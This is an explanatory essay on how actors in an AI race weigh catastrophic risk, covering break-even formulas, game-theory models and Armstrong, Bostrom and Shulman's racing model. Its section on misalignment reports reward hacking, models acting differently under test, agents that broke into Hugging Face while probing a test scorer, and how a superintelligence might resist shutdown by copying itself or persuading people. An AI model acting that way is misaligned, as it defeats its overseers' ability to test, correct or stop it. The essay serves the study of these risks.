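# How actors in an AI race weigh the risk that their own system destroys them

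## The choice, the actors and the terms needed to describe it

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between states, to build a far more capable artificial intelligence before anyone else does. The goal is usually either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would far outdo them at nearly all. The first to build such a system may gain enormous wealth and military strength. It may also be unable to control what it has built, and the resulting disaster would harm the builder along with everyone else.

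An actor in this position can build as fast as possible and hope to win. It can go more slowly, spend time and computing power on making the system safe, and accept a greater chance that a less careful rival finishes first. Or it can stop, though that alone does not stop the rival. Some in the field call the time and computing power spent on safety the "alignment tax".

Formal models usually reduce these options to two. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, let each of two countries choose either a baseline pace or a faster one with less effort to limit risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) have two states choose between racing and pausing. They put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if the winner raced and at zero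 if the winner paused, and they concede that a middle course of continuing with more care would be more realistic.

### Who decides

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races under way, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Company leaders control the pace of work most directly. Abraham and colleagues recount that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks and described this as necessary to win. A chief executive normally answers to a board of directors, which can replace him, and depends on investors for the money to train new systems. The board is only a weak check on him when a founder controls the votes.

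However, neither a chief executive nor a board can halt anyone else's work. Aguirre (2023) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that peacefully stopping a race between companies would require a national government to intervene, and that stopping one between countries would require unprecedented international coordination.

A head of government has wider powers than a chief executive. Successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions both to promote their own industry and to keep critical technology from competitors. But presidents do not decide alone either. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational player, but warn that this leaves out domestic politics. An American party that must fight a presidential election every four years may favour moves that run against the country's long-term interest. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments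 steer their firms, so that a country's choice is also its companies' choice. This simplifies the mathematics but ignores that a chief executive and a president may stand to gain quite different things, even if they agree on the odds of disaster.

### Misalignment and loss of control

A misaligned system is an AI system whose actual goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. A "goal" here is whatever the system's behaviour works towards, and the term does not imply consciousness. Developers of modern systems do not write the goals in by hand but train the system, in part by rewarding behaviour they like. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Second, many different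 goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so that the difference shows only after release. Testing does not reliably catch these problems, because the most advanced systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it. A misaligned system that they can still retrain or switch off may be dangerous, but it does not meet this definition. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them, so the episode fell short of full loss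 of control. If a system were superintelligent, its developers might discover such behaviour too late to stop it. As Rendall and colleagues point out, shutdown would thwart almost any goal such a system had. To avoid shutdown, it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it on.

A system meant to serve its builder could harm the builder without malice. More resources and more power help with nearly any goal, and a system that pursued the wrong one could use up things that people need in order to live. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants on land that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme, though they bear the ants no ill will. The builder is also at risk, because the builder lives in the same world as everyone else and, by holding the off switch, is the first obstacle in the system's way.

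The likelihood of any of this remains unsettled. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a 2023 review of the evidence that found no grounds for extreme confidence either way. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

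### Three kinds of danger

A weapon harms the enemy, so its owner has reason to fear using it only if the enemy can retaliate, and retaliation depends on a decision the enemy has yet to make. The owner can also build the weapon without using it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash's argument that AGI is different because, if the people worried about it are right, building it is the same action as using it.

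The economics of research races is based on ordinary accidents, which harm the owner of the technology. If a firm rushes out a technology that fails, it loses its investment, while a competitor that waited loses nothing and may even learn from the failure. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, observes that the standard models therefore cap the loss at the sunk investment.

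A shared disaster harms the system's owner and its rivals, even a rival that took every precaution or never built anything. Roussel and colleagues call this a "public cost". *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which studies races for risky technologies in general, counts uncontrolled proliferation and the accidental escalation of a crisis among such shared risks. Loss of control over a very powerful AI would be the extreme case. The nearest precedent may be the fear, during work on the first atomic bomb, that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. The bomb's makers calculated the probability before the test and found it small, but builders of advanced AI have no comparable calculation available to them.

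### Putting the stakes on one scale

To compare a safe win with a shared disaster, an actor has to measure both against the same baseline. The natural baseline is the world in which nobody builds the system, which is given a value of zero. Four quantities then describe one actor's situation.

- The value of a safe win, V, is what the actor gains by building the system first and keeping control of it.
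- The value of a safe loss, L, is what it gets when a rival builds a controlled system first.
- The disaster cost, D, is how bad loss of control is for the actor, written as a positive number.
- The own-system risk, q, is the probability that the system the actor builds escapes control and causes a disaster that also strikes the actor itself.

An actor that builds alone therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − q)V − qD. Suppose it values a safe win (V) at 10 and puts the loss from disaster (D) at 90. If its own-system risk (q) is 5 per cent, building is worth 9.5 − 4.5, or 5, which is more than the zero it gets if nobody builds. The break-even probability, q*, is the risk at which this expected payoff is zero.

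All four numbers are the actor's own judgements. L is the one whose sign people disagree about. It is positive if the loser shares in new medicines and cheaper goods, and negative if the winner uses its system to dominate. Someone who puts L very low may prefer a gamble on disaster to a rival's certain victory. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who liken this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that it could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

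### Three tools from game theory

Once a rival enters, an actor's best choice depends on what the rival does. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. It describes actors' incentives, which they may not follow. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) illustrates this with cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies get one. The fact that every city is pulling does not show whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

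A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. With invented numbers, and the first figure in each cell belonging to Anna, the situation looks like this:

| | Ben goes to Anna's favourite | Ben goes to his own favourite |
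|---|---|---|
| Anna goes to her own favourite | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Anna goes to Ben's favourite | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both outcomes in which they meet are equilibria. If they have met at Anna's favourite, leaving for his own would lower Ben's payoff from 2 to 1. We can use the concept to identify which outcomes would last, but not to predict which of them will occur.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the example of building nuclear weapons. Building a bomb costs a state 1 unit, and a state that has the bomb can take 2 units from an opponent that lacks it.

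| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A does not build | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B abstains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by abstaining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by abstaining. A therefore builds in either case, and B does too by the same reasoning. Each ends up with −1, when both could have had 0 by abstaining. Mutual building is the only equilibrium, and a promise to abstain is worth little unless it can be enforced.

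A stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. In a race of this kind, the outcome is stable if both sides hold back or if both race, and both sides prefer that both hold back. The same essay finds this pattern in the use of nuclear weapons rather than their construction. Each side can retaliate if attacked, but striking first weakens the other side's retaliation.

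| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| A strikes | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B refrains, A does worse by striking. But if A expects B to strike, A does better to strike too, getting −4 instead of −5. The problem in a stag hunt is therefore mistrust, since neither side wants to strike if it believes the other will refrain.

Researchers disagree about which of these games an AI race resembles. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the case for racing, which they present as based on the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues call the same structure a coordination game.

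### The letters in the main papers

The models use different symbols for much the same things, and sometimes the same symbol for different things.

| Work | V | L | D | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | (1 − S)V | SV | D | 1 − π |
| Abraham and colleagues | A | B | within c | within c |
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 | 1 − W | C | 1 − s |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | W | L | D, with the sign reversed | P(Doom) |

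In Tan's model, V is the value of the AGI itself, S is the share of that value the follower receives, and π is the probability that the system is safe. He also subtracts a sunk investment, I, from the builder's payoff whether or not disaster follows. He calls whoever deploys first the "Leader", whereas most other writers use "frontrunner" (or "leader") for an actor who is ahead during the race and "laggard" for one who is behind.

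In the model by Abraham and colleagues, both countries suffer c in full when AGI arrives if either has accelerated, so c behaves like the harm from a disaster already multiplied by its probability. Besides loss of control, c also covers instability between great powers and the misuse of AI to make weapons.

Many models use a safety level, s, which is the probability that the winner's system stays under control, so s = 1 − q. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model on which most of the others draw, also uses enmity, e, which measures how bad a rival's safe win is, from 0 (as good as one's own win) to 1 (as bad as disaster). Roussel and colleagues' W is similar, but when W is at its maximum, a rival's win is worth nothing to the loser, while disaster can be far worse than nothing.

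The models also differ in their zero point, the outcome against which they measure payoffs. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, it is a world where neither side builds. Abraham and colleagues instead assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, whatever the two choose. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, one state still wins when both pause, with a perfectly safe system. Their pause is closer to a slow and careful race than to not building at all, and a state that would accept it might still refuse a permanent ban.

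## The risk one actor would accept without a rival

An actor with no rival knows that if it does not build, nobody will. It therefore gains by building only if its own-system risk is below the break-even probability. Setting (1 − q)V − qD equal to zero gives V = q(V + D), and hence:

q* = V/(V + D)

The threshold V/(V + D) equals 1/(1 + D/V), so it depends only on the ratio of the harm from disaster, D, to the value of a safe win, V. If D is nine times V, the threshold is 10 per cent. With V at 10 and D at 90, for instance, the expected gain at that risk is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 90 = 9. If D is ninety-nine times V, the threshold is 1 per cent. If the actor must also make an investment I that it cannot recover, as in Tan's model, the threshold drops to (V − I)/(V + D). Some models of rivalry also use the basic threshold as the point at which mutual restraint becomes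 stable.

Two actors can agree that the own-system risk is 5 per cent and still disagree about whether to build, because one puts D/V at nine and the other at ninety-nine. Much of the literature on acceptable risk is an argument about this ratio.

### What fixes the ratio

D is the value of the future the actor would have had if nobody had built the system, since that is what a disaster takes away. V is the improvement on that future. An actor who is already rich and secure has a lot to lose and may gain little from becoming richer.

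Official valuations of life give a sense of the size of D. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that this implies a willingness to pay $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. By the same figure, a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone is worth running only if success brings each person about $100,000.

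The number of people at risk does not change D/V if the actor counts everyone's gains as well as everyone's losses, because both grow together. But a chief executive who weighs his company's profits against the lives of all humanity faces an enormous D/V, while one who weighs them against only his own life faces a much smaller one. An actor who leaves out future generations also has less to lose. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to run even larger ones.

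### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks when a benevolent planner should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. The working paper behind the article, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), starts from a world in which consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. Adopting AI raises growth to 10 per cent or, in a more extreme version, makes consumption infinite at once (a "singularity"). It also carries a one-time risk that everybody dies immediately. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero and the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times annual consumption per person.

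If U₀ is expected welfare without AI and U₁ is welfare with an AI that works, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − U₀/U₁. This is the break-even formula with D = U₀ and V = U₁ − U₀.

The risk an actor would accept depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, while at 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling. If risk aversion is 2 and a year at today's consumption is worth 6 units of well-being, the ceiling is 7. Infinite wealth then adds at most 1 unit a year, while extinction takes away 6. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the actor would accept a risk of extinction of up to 1/7, or about 14 per cent. But ordinary growth would deliver part of the extra unit anyway, which halves the threshold to 7.1 per cent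 with Jones's numbers.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives raise the risk a planner will accept because, in this model, an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year, whereas a third or fourth house adds little to a rich person's well-being. Lower mortality and extinction risk are also "in the same units", as Jones puts it, since death from cancer and death from AI count as the same loss. If AI cuts the death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, and even a cautious planner will accept a risk of extinction of more than one in four.

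Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a risk aversion of 2 and a singularity, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not improve health, because the future that extinction would destroy is valued more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because later generations would also live longer.

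The best choice also depends on the size of the risk, and can change sharply with it. In a simpler version of the model, the planner chooses how many years to run an AI that brings 10 per cent annual growth. If each year carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction and risk aversion is 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the best choice is not to start. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration.

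Jones acknowledges that his planner treats the certain death of 10 per cent of people and a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equally bad. Many people would consider the second far worse, so they would accept only a lower risk of extinction. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objects that the model ignores the vast future that extinction would prevent, and asks whether extra wealth would lose its value to digital people as it does to us.

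The model also does not let the planner wait for a safer system. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow a pause. In the August 2025 version, which corrects an error in the code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Lower thresholds, and impatience

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and find much lower thresholds. They assume that a well-behaved AI raises growth to 30 per cent and that the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. (Their table has 0.0028, which the text misprints as 0.0028 per cent.) With a risk aversion of 2, the limit is roughly one in 87,000, thousands of times lower than Jones's.

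Much of the gap comes from the level of consumption at which each model values life at zero. Jones starts from what Americans pay to reduce their risk of death. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At a risk aversion of 2, a year of life would then be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model, and further growth would add almost nothing to well-being. This is hard to reconcile with how people behave, so Growiec and Prettner's lowest thresholds deserve little weight.

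Their results at low risk aversion are closer to his. At a risk aversion of 1, the acceptable risk in the same example is 45 per cent. The low-aversion case matters because Growiec and Prettner expect a handful of political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide for everyone, and judge from their public lives that these people are unusually tolerant of existential risk.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that recognising a risk of extinction can weaken the incentive to prevent it. People who may not live long have a reason to enjoy things now. Having children offsets this if they care about their descendants, because somebody will still benefit from what they save, but extinction removes the descendants too. In the model, a family of constant size discounts future benefits at a rate equal to the annual extinction risk its members believe in. A benefit 50 years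 away keeps about 60 per cent of its value if they believe the risk is 1 per cent a year, but about 22 per cent if they believe it is 3 per cent. Spending money now to protect the distant future therefore looks less attractive as the perceived risk rises.

An actor who already expects doom has a smaller D in the break-even formula. In Jones's singularity scenario with a risk aversion of 2, adding a background extinction risk of 2 per cent a year that AI does not reduce raises the threshold from 7.1 to 9.5 per cent.

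Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, which is that people may still pay for a measure they believe will reduce the risk. This exception is large, because hardly anyone pays for safety work they expect to fail. The effect of extinction risk on discounting may also be too small to notice. They cite a meta-analysis in which adults discounted the future by about 33 per cent a year on average, and one or two percentage points of extinction risk would barely change that rate.

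### Bostrom on people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Here D is 40 years and V is 1,360, so the break-even probability is 1,360/1,400, or 97 per cent.

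The 97 per cent threshold is sensitive to its assumptions. If success added only 20 years of life, the same formula would give 33 per cent. Discounting future years at 3 per cent, with a constant death rate before and after success, lowers the threshold to about 44 per cent, because most of the 1,400 years are so distant that they count for little. Bostrom also notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His later models allow for this, which makes them more cautious.

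Bostrom does not treat 97 per cent as a reason to launch immediately, because an actor without a rival can wait while researchers make the system safer, though people continue to die in the meantime. Suppose that the own-system risk is 20 per cent, that one person in 40 dies each year, and that life after success is so long that the years before it hardly matter. Another year of work is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about two percentage points. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, since waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the finished system.

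The best launch date also varies from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A leader who considered only his own life expectancy could therefore want to launch earlier than would be best for most of his citizens.

The main objection is that the sum leaves out consent and future generations. Unlike a surgical patient, a builder risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who would refuse the risk. Counting future generations would also make D far larger. Bostrom said, when introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, that he had left the view that counts them for later work and that it would matter to any overall judgement. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and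 predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström already reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere goes back to 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion heated the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going, it could spread around the earth. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who then led the research. Hans Bethe checked the calculations and concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite.

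The best-known written analysis, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first test. It compares the energy that fusion would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, even on exaggerated assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. The smallest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures well above what the bombs then under consideration could produce. The three physicists still recommended further work, because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

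The evidence for Compton's reported threshold is weaker than the evidence for the physics. In a 1959 magazine article based on an interview with him, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), gives no such number. In it he recalls agreeing with Oppenheimer that nobody should make the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. In 1976 Bethe said there had been no probability to weigh, because ignition was impossible. The 1946 report gives an energy margin but no probability. Taken at face value, a threshold of three in a million would put D at about 333,000 times V, but Compton was also worried about a German bomb, so he was not choosing without a rival.

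In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release superintelligence. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni proposed that developers estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to AGI ends in loss of control. They had weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in four games and measured how the supervisors' success rate fell as the gap in ability grew. At one fairly large gap, their best arrangement succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in a debate game but under 15 per cent in the other three. Tegmark put the risk from highly advanced AI at about 90 per cent. He hoped that if several companies published such figures, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

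In 1946, Konopinski and his colleagues could deliberately overstate the danger and still show that known physical processes would put the fire out. That method is not available for a superintelligent system, because nobody has a comparable law for how one would behave. Performance in a few games may not carry over to such a system either. A published estimate would still be useful because outsiders could examine its assumptions, which they cannot do with a chief executive's hunch.

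### Where expected value describes people badly

People often depart from the break-even formula, especially when they face a loss. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had a larger expected loss, 3,200, yet 92 per cent chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80 per cent preferred the certain 3,000.

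People judge losses against what they have come to expect. A founder who has spent ten years and billions of dollars on AGI may see stopping as losing it, even though the formula values stopping at zero. He may then accept a risk above his break-even point to avoid that loss. Bostrom's surgery comparison could have a similar effect, because it presents ordinary life as a fatal illness. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which would make an actor facing a 1 per cent risk more cautious. Their questions were hypothetical and concerned modest sums of money, so applying either tendency to human extinction is a guess.

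The other difficulty is that nobody can estimate q well. Tan cites work by Martin Weitzman and by Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich to argue that such deep uncertainty calls for strong precaution, because ordinary expected-utility calculations break down. For example, as D grows without limit, the threshold V/(V + D) approaches zero and the actor must refuse even the tiniest risk, a rule few people would apply to every technology.

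The benefit of waiting is just as hard to estimate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company whose most advanced system would carry about 57 times the monthly risk a regulator allows. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, meeting the limit would take at least 17 months. If that research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take about 34 months, more than the 30 available. Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan bases the scenario on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including its estimate of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

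An actor without a rival can try to learn more before building. Suppose that V is 10, D is 90, and the own-system risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent. The average risk is 10 per cent, so building now has an expected value of zero. If a test could reveal the true risk, the actor would build only in the safer case, where building is worth 9. The chance to test first would therefore be worth 4.5, not counting the time and resources the test takes. Real tests would be less decisive. Bostrom models tests that can identify a clearly terrible system but usually cannot tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. This actor would break even at 10 per cent, but at 20 per cent it would have an expected loss of 10, as large as the gain from a safe win.

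## How competition lowers the safety each team chooses

Spending longer on safety delays an actor, and if the actor has a rival, the delay makes it more likely to lose the race. Armstrong and colleagues built a small model to show how far this pressure can lower safety. They published it in 2013 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and a journal version followed in *AI & Society* in 2016.

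### Capability, safety and score

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast its talent and money would let it move if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds first. The winner's system stays under control with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that strikes every team.

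Each unit of safety therefore lowers a team's score by one unit, and μ determines how much that matters. If μ is 1, the most capable possible team taking every precaution only ties with the least capable team taking none. If μ is 10, abandoning all precautions makes up for a tenth of the range in capability.

A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. In terms of the value of a safe win (V), the value of a safe loss (L) and the disaster cost (D):

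e = (V − L)/(V + D)

Enmity is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. It is 0.1 for an actor with V at 10, D at 90 and L at 0. If the actor expects a victorious rival to dominate it, so that L is −40, enmity rises to 0.5.

A small cut in safety has two effects for a team. It makes the team more likely to win, and turning a loss into a win is worth es, since the team then gets s instead of (1 − e)s. But if the team would have won anyway, it now wins with a more dangerous system. In equilibrium, the gain and the loss from a small cut are equal.

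### When nobody knows any team's capability

A team may know its budget and staff but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013. In their model, no team in this position can tell whether it is strong or weak, so all n teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. The cut changes the result only if the best rival was ahead by less than ε, which has a probability of ε/μ. The gain is therefore es × ε/μ. The loss is ε × 1/n, the extra danger multiplied by the chance that the team would have won anyway. Setting the two equal gives:

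s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

Suppose two teams race with μ = 1 and e = 1, where e = 1 means that each considers the other's victory as bad as disaster. If both took every precaution (a safety level of 1), each would have a 50 per cent chance of a safe win. If one team alone cut its safety to 0.9, it would have a 59.5 per cent chance of winning and about a 54 per cent chance of winning safely. Its rival has the same reason to cut, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. If one team then cut to 0.4, its chance of a safe win would fall from 25 to 24 per cent, so neither cuts further. Each team still wins half the races, but half of all races now end in disaster.

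### When each team knows only its own capability

A strong team can now take more precautions than a weak one and stay competitive. In equilibrium the most capable team still has the highest score, so in a two-team race a team of capability x wins with probability x/μ. The added risk from cutting its safety by ε therefore lowers its expected payoff by ε × x/μ.

The gain depends on how many possible rivals the cut overtakes. Let s′ be the rate at which safety rises with capability. A slightly stronger rival spends part of its advantage on safety, so for each extra unit of capability its score is only 1 − s′ higher. A cut of ε overtakes rivals that are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable, which raises the probability of winning by ε/(μ(1 − s′)). Multiplying by es and setting the gain equal to the loss gives es = x(1 − s′). The solution is s = x/(1 + e). With n teams there are more rivals to overtake,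 and the safety level becomes:

s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1)

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one with 0.2 chooses 0.1. The weak team seldom wins, so it loses little by making a win more dangerous.

If μ is also 1, the better of the two teams has an average capability of two-thirds. The winner's average safety is then one-third, and the risk of disaster is 67 per cent.

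### When everyone knows every capability

When information is public, only the two most capable teams matter. The more capable one wins, but it has to cut safety enough that the other does not want to overtake it.

If the leader's safety is s, the second team gets (1 − e)s by losing. It would be willing to win with a safety level as low as (1 − e)s, but no lower, because below that it would prefer to lose. The leader can be more careful than this only by the amount of its lead in capability, Δ. Hence s − (1 − e)s = Δ, and:

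s = Δ/e

Armstrong and colleagues give only the leader's safety level. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager confirm this result as a special case of a more general model and also derive the second team's safety level.

Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the second team chooses 0.3. Both score 0.2 (capability minus safety), and the leader wins the tie because it could pull ahead with a tiny cut in safety. The second team has no reason to cut further, since its expected payoff is 0.3 whether it wins or loses. If enmity were 1, the second team would be willing to cut its safety to zero, and the leader's safety would fall to 0.3, the size of its capability lead.

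### The risk of disaster in each case

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. In the table, a stands for e(n − 1) + 1. The formulas change once μ is large enough for some winners to choose complete safety.

| What teams know | Winner's safety, at most 1 | Risk of disaster at low μ | Risk of disaster at high μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) | 0, from μ = en |
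| Only their own | x/a | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)a) | aⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ), from μ = a |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), from μ = e |

These formulas give the following risks:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Nobody's known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
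| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

A higher μ always means less risk, because skipping precautions is then less likely to win the race. Near μ = 0, where capability hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change μ much, since it depends mostly on the technology. They suggest favouring lines of research in which skipping precautions gives little advantage.

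Lower enmity also reduces the risk, but the size of the reduction depends on what the teams know. When capabilities are public, or when nobody knows them, the risk for a given number of teams depends only on the ratio μ/e, so halving enmity lowers the risk as much as doubling μ. When teams know only their own capability, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 67 to 56 per cent, while doubling μ lowers it to 33 per cent.

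With two teams and μ = 1, this risk stays above 33 per cent even if enmity is almost zero. The pressure starts with the weakest teams, which lose little by being reckless because they so rarely win. Stronger teams use nearly all their advantage to be safer, so the scores are very close together. A strong team that took slightly more care would fall behind weaker, less careful rivals, and it would rather build the system itself than let one of them do it.

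Armstrong and colleagues propose reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) show that a binding promise that the winner will give away part of its profits would have a similar effect. If the teams valued the donations as highly as their own profits, pledging half of the profits would halve enmity.

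Armstrong and colleagues' model is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They conclude that the danger grows the more the teams know, but note that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when μ and e are both low, as in the third row of the table. At high μ, private knowledge is safer, because a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With public knowledge, the winning team takes risks whenever the top two are close in capability.

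### More teams

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With e = 1 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67 to 83 per cent in the other two cases.

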